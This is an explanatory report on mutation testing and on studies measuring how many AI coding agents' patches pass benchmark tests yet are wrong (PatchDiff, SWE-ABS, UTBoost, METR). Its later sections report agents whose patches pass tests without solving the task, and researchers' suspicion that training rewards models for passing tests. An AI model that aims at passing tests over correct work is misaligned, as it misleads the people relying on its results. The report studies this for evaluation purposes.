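A large test suite tends to kill more mutants and find more bugs than a small one because it has more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that this explains most of the apparent link between mutation score and finding bugs. They pooled developers' tests with generated ones for 231 Java bugs and 68 C bugs, then drew thousands of random test suites from each pool. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and finding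 the bug lay between 0.35 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When all the suites were the same size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

In the same study, Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test suites with the highest mutation scores to random suites of the same size. The difference in bug detection was statistically significant for 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs. The high-scoring suites were better at finding these bugs, by an average of 11% for Java and 46% for C.

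Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied that the correlations were misleading. A test suite either finds a bug or doesn't, and a yes-or-no result cannot correlate perfectly with a score that varies smoothly. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share *p* of the suites finds the bug, the highest possible correlation is

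*r*ₘₐₓ = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area above it. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the bug, and 0.58 when only a tenth of them do or when nine-tenths do.

One of their examples is a bug in a compiler with a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which expose it. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool misses any given one of those 23 tests with probability 0.9. The suite finds the bug with probability of about 1 − 0.9²³, or 0.91, so the correlation can be at most 0.56. Chen and colleagues observed 0.31, which is weak compared with 1 but fairly strong compared with 0.56. For another bug, which only one test exposed, fixing the size of the suites raised the correlation, though it should have fallen if size explained the link.

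They also object that no developer sets out to write exactly 600 tests. In their own experiment, they added tests one at a time by different rules and compared suites of equal size. Choosing tests that ran new code worked at least as well as choosing tests that killed new mutants, until the tests covered all the code they could. After that, switching to tests that killed new mutants found more bugs than continuing with coverage or picking tests at random.

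Four of the researchers behind this reply, including Just, also worked on the 2014 study, and two of them worked on the Google study, so the favourable evidence comes from overlapping teams. Both sides found that killing more mutants can lead to better tests, but they disagree about how much the mutation score predicts. A surviving mutant is therefore most useful as a suggestion for a test to write, and a mutation score is a poor basis for ranking test suites of different sizes.

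Scores are also hard to compare between studies. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, one set of tests scores 26.09% if the calculation counts mutants in code that no test executes as survivors, and 41.38% if it excludes them.

### Why nobody can find every equivalent mutant

M4 is easy to recognise as equivalent, but no program can recognise every equivalent mutant. Suppose someone had written a perfect equivalence checker. Take any program `P`, and put it in this function:

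```python
def f():
    P()
    return 0    # the mutant returns 1
```

If `P` finishes, the function returns 0 and the mutant returns 1, so they differ. If `P` runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

Tools can still recognise many equivalent mutants. In Java, the size of a collection is never negative, so changing a test for "size equals 0" to "size is at most 0" has no effect. For the rest, a person has to read the code, which takes several minutes per mutant. Until someone does, a score of 3/4 could mean that the tests have a gap or that they are as good as they can be. This matters less when comparing two test suites on the same mutants, so Just and colleagues left the equivalent ones in.

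### Mutation testing at Google

Rerunning the tests for every mutant takes a lot of computing. In a sample of 5,000 code changes at Google, Petrović and colleagues found that the traditional method would generate a median of 820 mutants per change. If the relevant tests take a minute, that is almost 14 hours of machine time for one change, and Google's developers submit about 60,000 changes a day.

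Google therefore mutates only lines that the current change adds or edits and that at least one test runs. It makes at most one mutant per line. This limit alone cuts the median number of mutants from 820 to 77. It loses little information, because in more than 90% of lines either all the possible mutants survive or none do. The system chooses an operator that has worked well in similar code, runs the tests that cover the line, and shows some of the survivors to the author and reviewers. Reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, or "Not useful".

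Developers at first judged 85% of the mutants unproductive, meaning they were equivalent or a test to kill them would not improve the suite. For example, a mutant might change the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect that, but it would also fail whenever someone harmlessly adjusted the capacity. Google's engineers wrote more than a hundred rules for skipping such code, which cut the median number of mutants per change further, from 77 to 7. The productive share rose from 15% to 89%, although reviewers gave explicit feedback on only about 3% of the mutants they saw.

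The first and most effective rules skipped logging, configuration flags, and time-related operations such as deadlines and timeouts. Others skip caches and calls that reserve memory. These rules make sense for a tool that has to keep busy programmers' attention, but they exclude from mutation some code where faults like Version B's slowness can arise. A project that expects its inputs to grow would need separate tests for that code.

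Showing developers surviving mutants seems to change how they work. Petrović and colleagues compared files where developers had repeatedly been shown surviving mutants with files where they saw only coverage. Over time, developers edited more tests for the first group, and those tests killed a growing share of new mutants. But projects chose whether to use the system, so teams that already cared about testing may account for some of the difference.

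Mutating only the changed lines also suits agents, because a patch changes few lines. Goel and colleagues planted bugs in agents' patches and measured the shares of those bugs that the tests caught, which are in effect mutation scores.

### Mutants written by language models

A mutation operator can swap `<` for `>` regardless of what the program is for, whereas a language model can read the code and write a mistake that someone might make, such as M1. It could also replace an algorithm with a wrong one, the kind of bug for which Just and colleagues found no operator.

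Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, gave a model a piece of code, its existing tests and an earlier privacy bug, and asked for a similar bug. The system stopped at the first mutant in each class (a unit of code) that compiled and passed the existing tests. This yielded 9,095 mutants from 10,795 classes, far fewer than mutation operators would produce, and all were meant to resemble privacy bugs.

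Many of these mutants were useless. A quarter were trivially identical to the original code, whereas rule-based tools usually produce 10% to 15% equivalent mutants of all kinds. Foster and colleagues had a model look for the equivalent ones. It was right 79% of the time when it called a mutant equivalent, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. No checker can be right about every program, but one this accurate would save people from reading many equivalent mutants.

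A model can also write a slow mutant, for instance by replacing Version C's dictionary with Version B's list. The tester still needs a long input list and a time limit to kill it. A model that overlooked duplicates that were further apart when it wrote a patch may overlook them again when it writes the mutants. Using a different model may help, and so may supplying real bugs from the project's past, as Foster and colleagues did.

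## Tests that protect later revisions

Version B passes the test on `[3, 1, 3]` that kills the mutant M1, so the test reveals no bug in it. The test will be useful only if a later edit introduces a bug that it detects. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) formally define such tests in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* and distinguish them from tests that find a bug in the change under review.

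### Hardening and catching tests

The definitions use a sequence of revisions. Each revision *R* has a parent, the version it started from. A test *t* passes or fails on *R*, and the oracle determines which it should do. A weak hardening test passes now and would rightly fail on some possible next revision *R*′:

Passes(*t*, *R*) and there exists *R*′ such that Parent(*R*′) = *R*, Fails(*t*, *R*′) and Oracle(*t*, *R*′) = fail

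A strong hardening test must also be correct to pass on *R*, which adds the condition Oracle(*t*, *R*) = pass. A weak catching test is any test that fails on *R*, and a strong catching test is one that is also correct to fail.

Harman and colleagues illustrate this with a database in which each new product should start with an empty list of supplier locations. Here are two ways to check that:

```python
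locs = Product().get_supplier_locs()

assert not locs                              # loose check
assert locs is not None and len(locs) == 0   # strict check
```

In Python, `not locs` is true for an empty list and also for `None`, which means there is no list. If the current code wrongly returns `None`, the loose check still passes, so it is only a weak hardening test. It would detect a later revision that gave every new product a supplier, but it misses the existing bug. The strict check fails on `None`, which makes it a strong catching test.

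If the current code is right, both checks are strong hardening tests. When a later change introduces the `None` bug, only the strict check catches it. So whether a test is weak or strong depends on both the test and the revision.

Most test generators keep only tests that pass on the current code, because they treat its behaviour as correct. Harman and colleagues call this the Regression Only Trap, since such tests can't reveal a bug in a new change. They can also make the bug harder to remove. If Version A has a bug and Version B fixes it, a test written to match Version A's output would fail on Version B, and the developer might think the fix was wrong.

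*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured this problem with 60,780 faults injected into 145 pull requests. The generated tests enforced 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the intended code. They revealed only 2.4% to 4.8%. After several more commits, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. Harman and colleagues recommend that an engineer confirm each generated test before keeping it, a check that may take only seconds.

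### How likely is the next revision?

The condition "there exists a possible next revision" is easy to meet. A test that `unique([])` returns `[]` is a strong hardening test for all three versions of `unique`, because someone could replace the function's body with `return None`, though hardly anyone would. The definition excludes tests that can never fail, such as `assert True`, but an absurd future revision satisfies it as well as a likely one.

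A more useful measure would weight each revision by its probability:

protection = the sum of P(*R*′) over all faulty revisions *R*′ on which *t* fails

A test's score is the chance that the next revision contains a fault that the test detects. The `[3, 1, 3]` test scores higher than the empty-list test because a programmer could plausibly rewrite the function as Version A.

A test also causes problems if it fails on a correct revision. In another of Harman and colleagues' examples, a test fails whenever some code passes an empty value to a function that can't handle one. The test looks flawless until someone improves the function to handle empty values, after which it fails on correct code.

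Nobody knows the real probabilities, so Harman and colleagues suggest estimating the number of faults a test detects, either with mutants or by counting the bugs that still reach users. But a plain count of mutants gives every fault equal weight, so it doesn't show which gaps in the tests will matter later.

### Mutants that later versions kill

Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025), in *Latent Mutants*, looked for those gaps in project histories. They took 547 past revisions of 13 open-source Java projects and generated 131,308 mutants with Pitest, a mutation tool. Of these, 14,747 (11.2%) survived the tests that existed at the time. Pitest works on compiled code, so the researchers had to recreate the survivors in the source code, and they succeeded for 12,239.

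They then planted the same fault in each later version of the project. Whenever developers had edited the file containing it, the researchers reran that version's tests. They called a mutant latent if it made a new test fail within 365 days. They excluded mutants that took longer to kill and survivors they couldn't follow for a full year, which left 10,383 mutants.

| What happened to the mutant | Number | Share |
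|---|---|---|
| A later version's tests killed it | 364 | 3.5% |
| It was still alive after a year | 5,056 | 48.7% |
| Developers deleted or rewrote the mutated code first | 4,963 | 47.8% |

The 364 latent mutants were 3.5% of the surviving mutants that the researchers followed and 0.28% of all 131,308 mutants. One mathematics library accounted for 136 of the 364, and three projects had none.

Latent mutants lasted 104 days and 136 revisions on average, though half lasted 51 days or less. The one-year limit lowers these figures because it excluded about 43% of the mutants that later tests eventually killed. Without the limit, the average is 425 days.

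For 334 of the 364 latent mutants, the mutated line was still unchanged when a test killed the mutant. Sohn and colleagues attribute these kills to changes in related code, but new tests could also have been responsible. Either way, retesting a suspicious line only when someone edits it would miss most of these cases.

A later kill shows that the project's tests eventually checked some behaviour they had previously missed. Sohn and colleagues reasonably infer that developers saw value in writing those tests, but a test written for another purpose can kill a mutant by accident, and so can a test that fails at random. Because the mutant was never part of the real product, killing it doesn't prove that a real bug existed there or that an earlier test would have prevented one. A mutant's survival for a year also proves little, because the mutant may be equivalent to the original code.

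Few surviving mutants are latent, so it would help to know in advance which ones are. Sohn and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which of the three fates each mutant would meet. The model used the mutation operator and the age and edit history of the surrounding code. Its accuracy was 86%, but its balanced accuracy was only 67%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of mutants classified correctly in each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Random guessing scored 34%.

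A made-up example shows how the two figures can differ so much. A model labels 1,000 surviving mutants in the proportions above: 35 latent, 487 still alive and 478 overwritten. It correctly labels 90% of each large group but only 7 of the 35 latent mutants.

accuracy = (7 + 438 + 430) / 1,000 ≈ 88%

balanced accuracy = (20% + 90% + 90%) / 3 ≈ 67%

So a model could get scores close to the reported ones while missing four-fifths of the latent mutants. Sohn and colleagues also had their model rank mutants by how likely they were to be latent. The ranking had a mean average precision of 0.34, compared with 0.13 for a random order and 1 for a ranking with every latent mutant at the top. The ranking could help a tester decide where to look first, but a tester who looked only at the top of the list would miss many latent mutants. Code age was the most informative feature, and latent mutants tended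 to be in code that developers had recently written or changed.

### Writing tests for a chosen fault

A team can also start from the faults it most wants to avoid. Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener, or ACH, is the system in which Foster and colleagues had a model write mutants that resembled past privacy bugs. Its main purpose is to write tests that kill those mutants. It works in four steps:

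1. An engineer describes a concern or supplies an earlier bug. One concern, from Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025), is that the software might share messages with the wrong people.
2. A model writes similar bugs, and ACH keeps the mutants that pass the existing tests and do not seem equivalent.
3. A model writes new tests, and ACH keeps those that pass consistently on the original and fail on the mutant.
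4. An engineer reviews each test.

Each proposed test therefore detects at least one fault that the existing tests miss. An engineer who accepts the test also confirms that the original behaviour is right, which makes the test a strong hardening test. For Version B of `unique`, the system might write M1 and then the test for `[3, 1, 3]`.

ACH produced 571 tests from 4,660 mutants that the model classified as not equivalent. Almost half of the tests (49%) ran no new lines of code, so a tool that aimed only at coverage would have discarded them. Foster and colleagues compared ACH with such a tool and estimated that the coverage tool killed 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH killed 15%. ACH had an advantage because it had access to the mutants.

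Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, although of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% relevant. The acceptance rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect team culture. These figures show that engineers found most of the tests worth having, but not how often the tests will catch a bug.

### Writing tests when the change arrives

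A hardening test may run for years before someone makes a change that it can detect. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead generates tests after a change arrives. It selects high-risk changes and tests them overnight, using spare computing capacity.

Suppose a program uses Version B of `unique`, and a developer submits a change that replaces it with Version C to make it faster. The system's "intent-aware" method would work like this:

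1. A model reads the code, title and summary of the change, infers its purpose and lists what could go wrong. One risk is that the faster function might reject items that have no hash.
2. The model turns this risk into a mutant of the parent version. Here, the mutant is a copy of Version B that raises an error when it receives a dictionary.
3. The model writes a test that passes on the parent and fails on the mutant. For instance, the test might give the function two identical dictionaries and expect one back.
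4. The system runs the test on the submitted change. Version C raises an error, so the test fails and is a weak catch.
5. Fixed rules and several language models judge whether the failure is likely to be a bug. If it looks serious enough, a member of the team asks the developer whether the new behaviour is intended.

The mutant doesn't have to match the actual bug, because a test written for one fault may detect another. A simpler method, which Becker and colleagues call "dodgy diff", is to treat the submitted change itself as the mutant and look for tests that distinguish it from its parent revision.

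Step 5 is necessary because a change that works as intended can make a test fail. Harman and colleagues imagine a change titled "add location details to lookup query". A test that expects the location to be empty will fail, and the title alone shows that the failure is harmless.

Becker and colleagues compared their two methods with tests that ACH and an older tool, TestGen-LLM, generated for the parent version without access to the change. They also counted how many of the tests that had failed on a change during ordinary hardening work happened to pass on its parent. The comparison covered 22,126 tests.

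| Method | Tests | Passed on the parent, failed on the change | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed during hardening work | 13,001 | 0.2% | not reported |
| TestGen-LLM, any passing test | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 0.9% | not reported |
| ACH | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

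The intent-aware method found a weak catch for 7.9% of changes, about twice as many as any method that was not given the change. But almost all weak catches were false alarms. The automatic judges eliminated the least promising ones, which cut human review by about 70%.

Over about six weeks, the team contacted engineers about 41 catches. The engineers confirmed 8 as bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. That is encouraging for a newly deployed system, but the team had picked these 41 from a larger pool, and a randomly chosen weak catch would be much less likely to be a bug. Becker and colleagues also can't say how many bugs the system missed. Engineers dismissed false alarms within a few minutes, partly because the change was still fresh in their minds and they didn't have to read any test code.

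Similar methods have worked outside Meta. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, had a model write tests, ran them before and after each pull request, and compared any differences with the request's stated purpose. This found 19 regression bugs in popular Python projects. Each request took 12.3 minutes to check and cost $0.003 in model fees. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) describes a system that lists which behaviours should change and which should stay the same, then writes tests from that list. Its benchmark of 154 Python pull requests with verified labels can also be used to compare other methods.

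All these comparisons need a parent that behaves correctly. If an agent has just written `unique` for the first time, there is no earlier version to compare it with, so the tester has to infer the right behaviour from the task description.

Harman and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to old code. A tool would delete a function, resubmit it as though it were new, and generate tests using comments and past pull requests as evidence of what the function should do. They particularly want to find bugs whose effects other code currently hides. Suppose the only code that calls Version A puts the result into a set, which removes any duplicates Version A leaves behind. The program works until someone removes the set. Harman and colleagues present this use as a research problem and have not tested it.

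### What a 1% failure rate is worth

Becker and colleagues also estimate that a single test written for an unknown future has about a 1% chance of failing on the next change to the code it covers. With several tests per change, the chance that at least one fails is higher, as the last column of the table shows. The estimate for ACH rests on only six failing tests. Meta had also flagged the changes as risky, so ordinary changes may cause fewer failures.

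If each change has a 1% chance of making a test fail, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* changes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% for three changes and 63% for a hundred. A typical function has only a few revisions, so most tests of a single function will probably never fail. A test of code that calls dozens of other functions has more opportunities to fail, because a change to any of them could break it.

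The value of the test depends on how many of its failures reveal real bugs. Suppose catching a bug early saves 10 hours of work and investigating a false alarm takes half an hour. If a share *s* of the failures are real, the average failure saves

10*s* − 0.5(1 − *s*) hours

This is positive when *s* is above about 5%. If *s* is 20%, an average failure saves 1.6 hours. At one failure per hundred changes, the test saves about a minute per change, so it makes up for a five-minute review after about five changes. If *s* is 2%, the test wastes more time than it saves, however long the project keeps it.

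Becker and colleagues did not measure *s* for hardening tests. Their rate of 8 in 41 is close to 20%, but it applies to catches that people had already selected as promising. The true share for an unselected test could be above or below 5%.

Meta (2026) argues that tests for unknown changes often catch nothing or raise false alarms, and that its just-in-time tests need no maintenance because nobody keeps them. That is a good argument against keeping every test a model can generate. But the 1% figure is an average over tests that tools generated without regard to which changes were likely, and some changes are easier to foresee.

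For example, a developer who finds that Version C crashes on customer records might well replace it with Version B. A test that runs `unique` on a million different numbers, with a time limit, would catch the resulting slowdown. A just-in-time system would catch it only if the model identified large inputs as a risk and its test used one. A team could therefore keep a few tests for changes it expects and generate others as changes arrive.

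Just-in-time testing can also supply some of the tests for the permanent suite. In one month, Becker and colleagues' two methods generated 8,797 tests, of which 7,987 passed on the submitted changes. The passing tests found no bugs in those changes, but engineers could review them and add the useful ones to the suite.

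## Agent patches that pass the tests and are already wrong

Hardening tests guard against later edits, but Version A of `unique` passes today's test and is already wrong.

Several teams have estimated how many agent patches are like Version A. They took patches that had passed a benchmark's tests and either ran more tests on them or showed them to the code's maintainers. Their estimates range from about a tenth of passing patches to about half, largely because the teams defined failure differently.

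### Overfitting in program repair

Programs that repair other programs had this problem before language models wrote code. A typical repair tool received a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test, and it tried small edits until every test passed. Given today's one test for `unique`, such a tool might stop at this:

```python
def unique(items):
    return items[1:]
```

This function drops the first item, which correctly turns `[3, 3, 1]` into `[3, 1]` but gives the wrong answer for most other lists. Program repair researchers call a patch overfitted when it passes the tests but doesn't solve the task in general.

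Wang and colleagues review three studies from 2015 that showed how common overfitting was. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* found that most of the plausible patches it examined amounted to deleting a feature. A deleted feature can't fail, and the tests still pass if none of them checks that the feature works. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* judged only 11 of 84 plausible patches for Java bugs to be correct. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* found that a second test suite, hidden from the repair tool, helped expose the wrong patches.

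SWE-bench hides its tests from agents, so an agent can't keep trying edits until those tests pass. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that findings about repair tools may not apply to agents. An agent whose wrong patch passes hidden tests has more likely misread the issue or overlooked a case than fitted the patch to the tests.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' own

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff that looks for a test on which an agent's patch and the reference patch give different results. This is a form of differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing what they do. PatchDiff works in four steps:

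1. It skips any agent patch that matches the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. Developers probably have definite expectations about these functions, since they test them.
3. A language model reads both patches, the surrounding code and the recorded calls. It reasons about how the patches might differ and writes ten candidate test files for each function. If tests fail on both versions, the model gets two chances to repair them.
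4. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version. It keeps a test only if the test always passes on one version and fails at least once on the other, which removes most tests that fail at random.

Three agents available by early 2025 produced 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified. PatchDiff found a difference from the reference patch in 260 of them (29.6%).

A patch can behave differently from the reference without being wrong. Suppose the reference patch for `unique` is Version C and an agent submits Version B. Given a list of dictionaries, Version B returns the right answer, while Version C stops with an error. PatchDiff would flag the agent's patch for this difference, even though the reference is the one that fails.

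Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Most of the undecided cases depended on details that the issue did not specify. In one, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file. The reference patch and the agent's patch both fixed that, but only the reference patch left a reloaded figure with access to its canvas, the object that draws it. The issue did not specify whether users needed that access.

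Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the issue but broke something else, as CodeStory's SymPy patch did. Another 6 solved only part of the issue. The remaining 5 contained harmful extra changes or plain mistakes, such as an error handler that referred to an error type the file didn't define.

If the same proportion holds for all 260 patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the project's own tests although PatchDiff had found no difference. The total would then be about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

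Running a project's full test suite before merging would catch many of these faults. Half of the 22 wrong patches failed tests that the project already had but that SWE-bench does not run, so their faults were latent only relative to the benchmark. Extrapolating from the other 11 suggests that only about 4% of the plausible patches were clearly wrong and still passed every test the developers had written. That is a small sample, and the estimate leaves out the undecided patches.

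### Writing wrong patches on purpose

PatchDiff needs an agent's patch to compare with the reference. In *SWE-ABS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthen a benchmark's tests before any agent submits a patch. They have a model write wrong patches, then write tests that those patches fail.

Suppose Version B of `unique` is the reference patch and `[3, 3, 1]` is the only test. SWE-ABS would treat the task as follows:

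1. A model reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests, including unusual cases.
2. The model looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program-slicing tool finds the lines that affect the changed code or that the changed code affects. For the line `if item not in kept`, the slice includes the line that creates `kept`, the loop that supplies `item`, and the lines that extend and return the list. In a function this short, the slice is the whole function. In a long one, it leaves out unrelated lines.
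4. A coverage tool lists the lines in the slice that no test has run, and the model writes tests for them. The original test already runs every line of Version B, so this step adds nothing here.
5. The model writes up to two mutants of the reference patch. Each should be wrong in a way that matters to the issue and should still pass the original tests. The mutant M1, which checks only the last kept item, fits that description.
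6. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
7. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests so far, the model writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference passes. For M1, that could be `[3, 1, 3]`. If an equivalent mutant fails a test, the test is too strict and the model loosens it.

One of the real mutants came from a task about a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The issue required the program to accept the word in any mix of uppercase and lowercase letters. The mutant had a bug that a programmer could easily introduce: it accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the original tests because they used only the first two spellings.

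The voting models agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 mutants, but the slicing tool examines only the function or class that the patch changed. If the patch breaks a distant module, the slice won't include the affected lines.

Yu, Cao and colleagues also measured each stage's contribution. The model's first batch of tests rejected at least one passing agent patch on 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Tests for unexecuted lines added 8 tasks, and tests aimed at mutants added another 53, bringing the total to 251. Most of the improvement therefore came from simply asking a capable model for more tests.

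### One passing patch in five

The paper's main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Python accepts only text for these settings, so the developers' patch converts the password with `str()`. The original test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so twenty-five agent patches passed without the conversion. They failed when SWE-ABS tested a number as the password.

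This failure meets the definition of a latent defect, so it counts against the 25 patches. The rule about text is part of Python, so it was knowable when the patches were written, and a patch with `str()` is no more complex than one without. But a team that always writes its password in quotation marks would never see the failure.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran their tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 patches, or 19.78%, failed. The top entry, the agent TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points across the entries.

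SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are harder, but its tests are no better. The researchers sampled 150 of its tasks that at least one agent had passed, and for 97 of them, the researchers' new tests rejected a patch that had passed the original tests.

Because the model saw the reference patch, its tests could reject a good patch that worked differently. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 53 tasks where a test required some detail of the reference patch. One test capped certain output at 42 characters, a limit that the developers had chosen but that was not in the issue. The researchers corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely leaves 1,683 rejections, which is 15.2% of the passing patches.

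That check makes it unlikely that overly strict tests explain most of the rejections. But the researchers were judging their own tests, and their method has no category for undecided cases. SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong whenever it fails a test that passed inspection, while Wang and colleagues set aside two-thirds of the differing patches they inspected because the issue did not settle whether the patches were correct. This difference in method, a stronger model writing the tests, and a different set of agents probably each explain part of the gap between 11% and 20%.

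The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. They found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. Most of the rest involved the wrong type of value or a boundary case such as an empty input. In slides for the conference, Yu, Cao and colleagues give 46 and 29 for the two largest groups, so the categories evidently leave room for judgement. They suspect that training contributes to the errors in the patches because it rewards models for passing tests.

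### Better models and better agents

SWE-ABS's published scores also show how the problem varies between models. Yu, Cao and colleagues list 29 models that ran in the same simple agent program, which gave them little more than a command line. Dividing each model's drop in score by its original score gives the share of its apparent successes that the new tests removed.

For the four models with the highest original scores, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 21% to 23% of each model's passing patches were wrong. For the four with the lowest, which had solved only 8% to 13% of the tasks, it was 27% to 30%. The stronger models solved many more tasks, but their passing patches were only slightly less likely to be wrong. This may be partly because they also passed harder tasks, where it is easier to overlook something.

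The software around a model made a larger difference. It supplies the model's tools and instructions and decides when to stop.

| Model | Software around it | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS tests | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | simple command-line program | 70.6% | 54.4% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonar Foundation Agent | 75.0% | 64.2% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | simple command-line program | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% |
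| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 71.8% | 61.2% | 15% |

The teams may have run the models with different settings, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. But it suggests that a rate of one wrong patch in five isn't determined by the model alone, and that a project might reduce it considerably by changing how its agent works.

All these entries date from 2025, and the newest models in them are Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The figures are therefore for agents about a year old, and several generations of models have been released since.

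### Why UTBoost strengthened both 26 tasks and 10

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same lead researcher, found far fewer weak tests. UTBoost has a model read the issue and the existing tests, choose the files, functions and lines where new tests belong, and write them. It then runs the new tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches. When an agent's patch and the reference patch get different results, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

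In one task, a plotting library had to fit a curve to pairs of numbers, *x* and *y*, when some values were missing. The original test had missing values in both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. UTBoost added a test in which only *x* had a missing value, and the patch failed.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and new tests showed that 92 (15.7%) were wrong. That percentage covers only tasks known to have weak tests, so it is a poor estimate of the error rate among passing patches in general.

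UTBoost also found that SWE-bench's parser, which reads test results from a log, sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test. Correcting the parser exposed 79 more wrong patches that had counted as passes.

*SWE-ABS* counts only 10 tasks as strengthened by UTBoost, because the new tests for a task must reject at least one patch in its own collection. That collection consists of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading entries at the end of 2025. Yu, Zhu and colleagues, who developed UTBoost, had used older patches from the whole leaderboard. A test that caught a weak agent's mistake in 2024 doesn't add to the *SWE-ABS* count if none of the 30 leading entries made the same mistake.

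The difference affects how much better the newer method looks. *SWE-ABS* reports that it strengthened 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost, based on counts of 251 and 10. With UTBoost's own count of 26, the ratio is about 10. The newer method also used GPT-5 where UTBoost used GPT-4o, and it showed the model the reference patch. Seeing that patch makes it easier for the model to write tests that wrong answers fail, but also makes it more likely to write tests that require details found only in the reference.

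### What maintainers would merge

A test suite can't check everything that matters to a project's maintainers. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether good patches were failing the tests, which seemed to be rare.

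The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one years earlier. So a rejection is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, for instance, its adjusted rate is 50%.

On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores before the adjustment and 24 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

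Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance too long or inconsistent with the project's style, so their rejections don't measure how many patches contain latent defects. Poor code is mostly technical debt, and it became a more prominent complaint as models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the benchmark's tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its additional passing patches fell short on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

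METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But each agent had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments the way a human contributor would. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems. The newest model in its study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

Cognition's FrontierCode automatically grades patches against criteria that maintainers wrote. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker, a criterion that a maintainer would require it to meet before merging. Otherwise, its score depends on which criteria it meets and how much weight each carries.

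In one check, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code. They have to fail, because a test that passes on the broken code can't show that the agent repaired anything.

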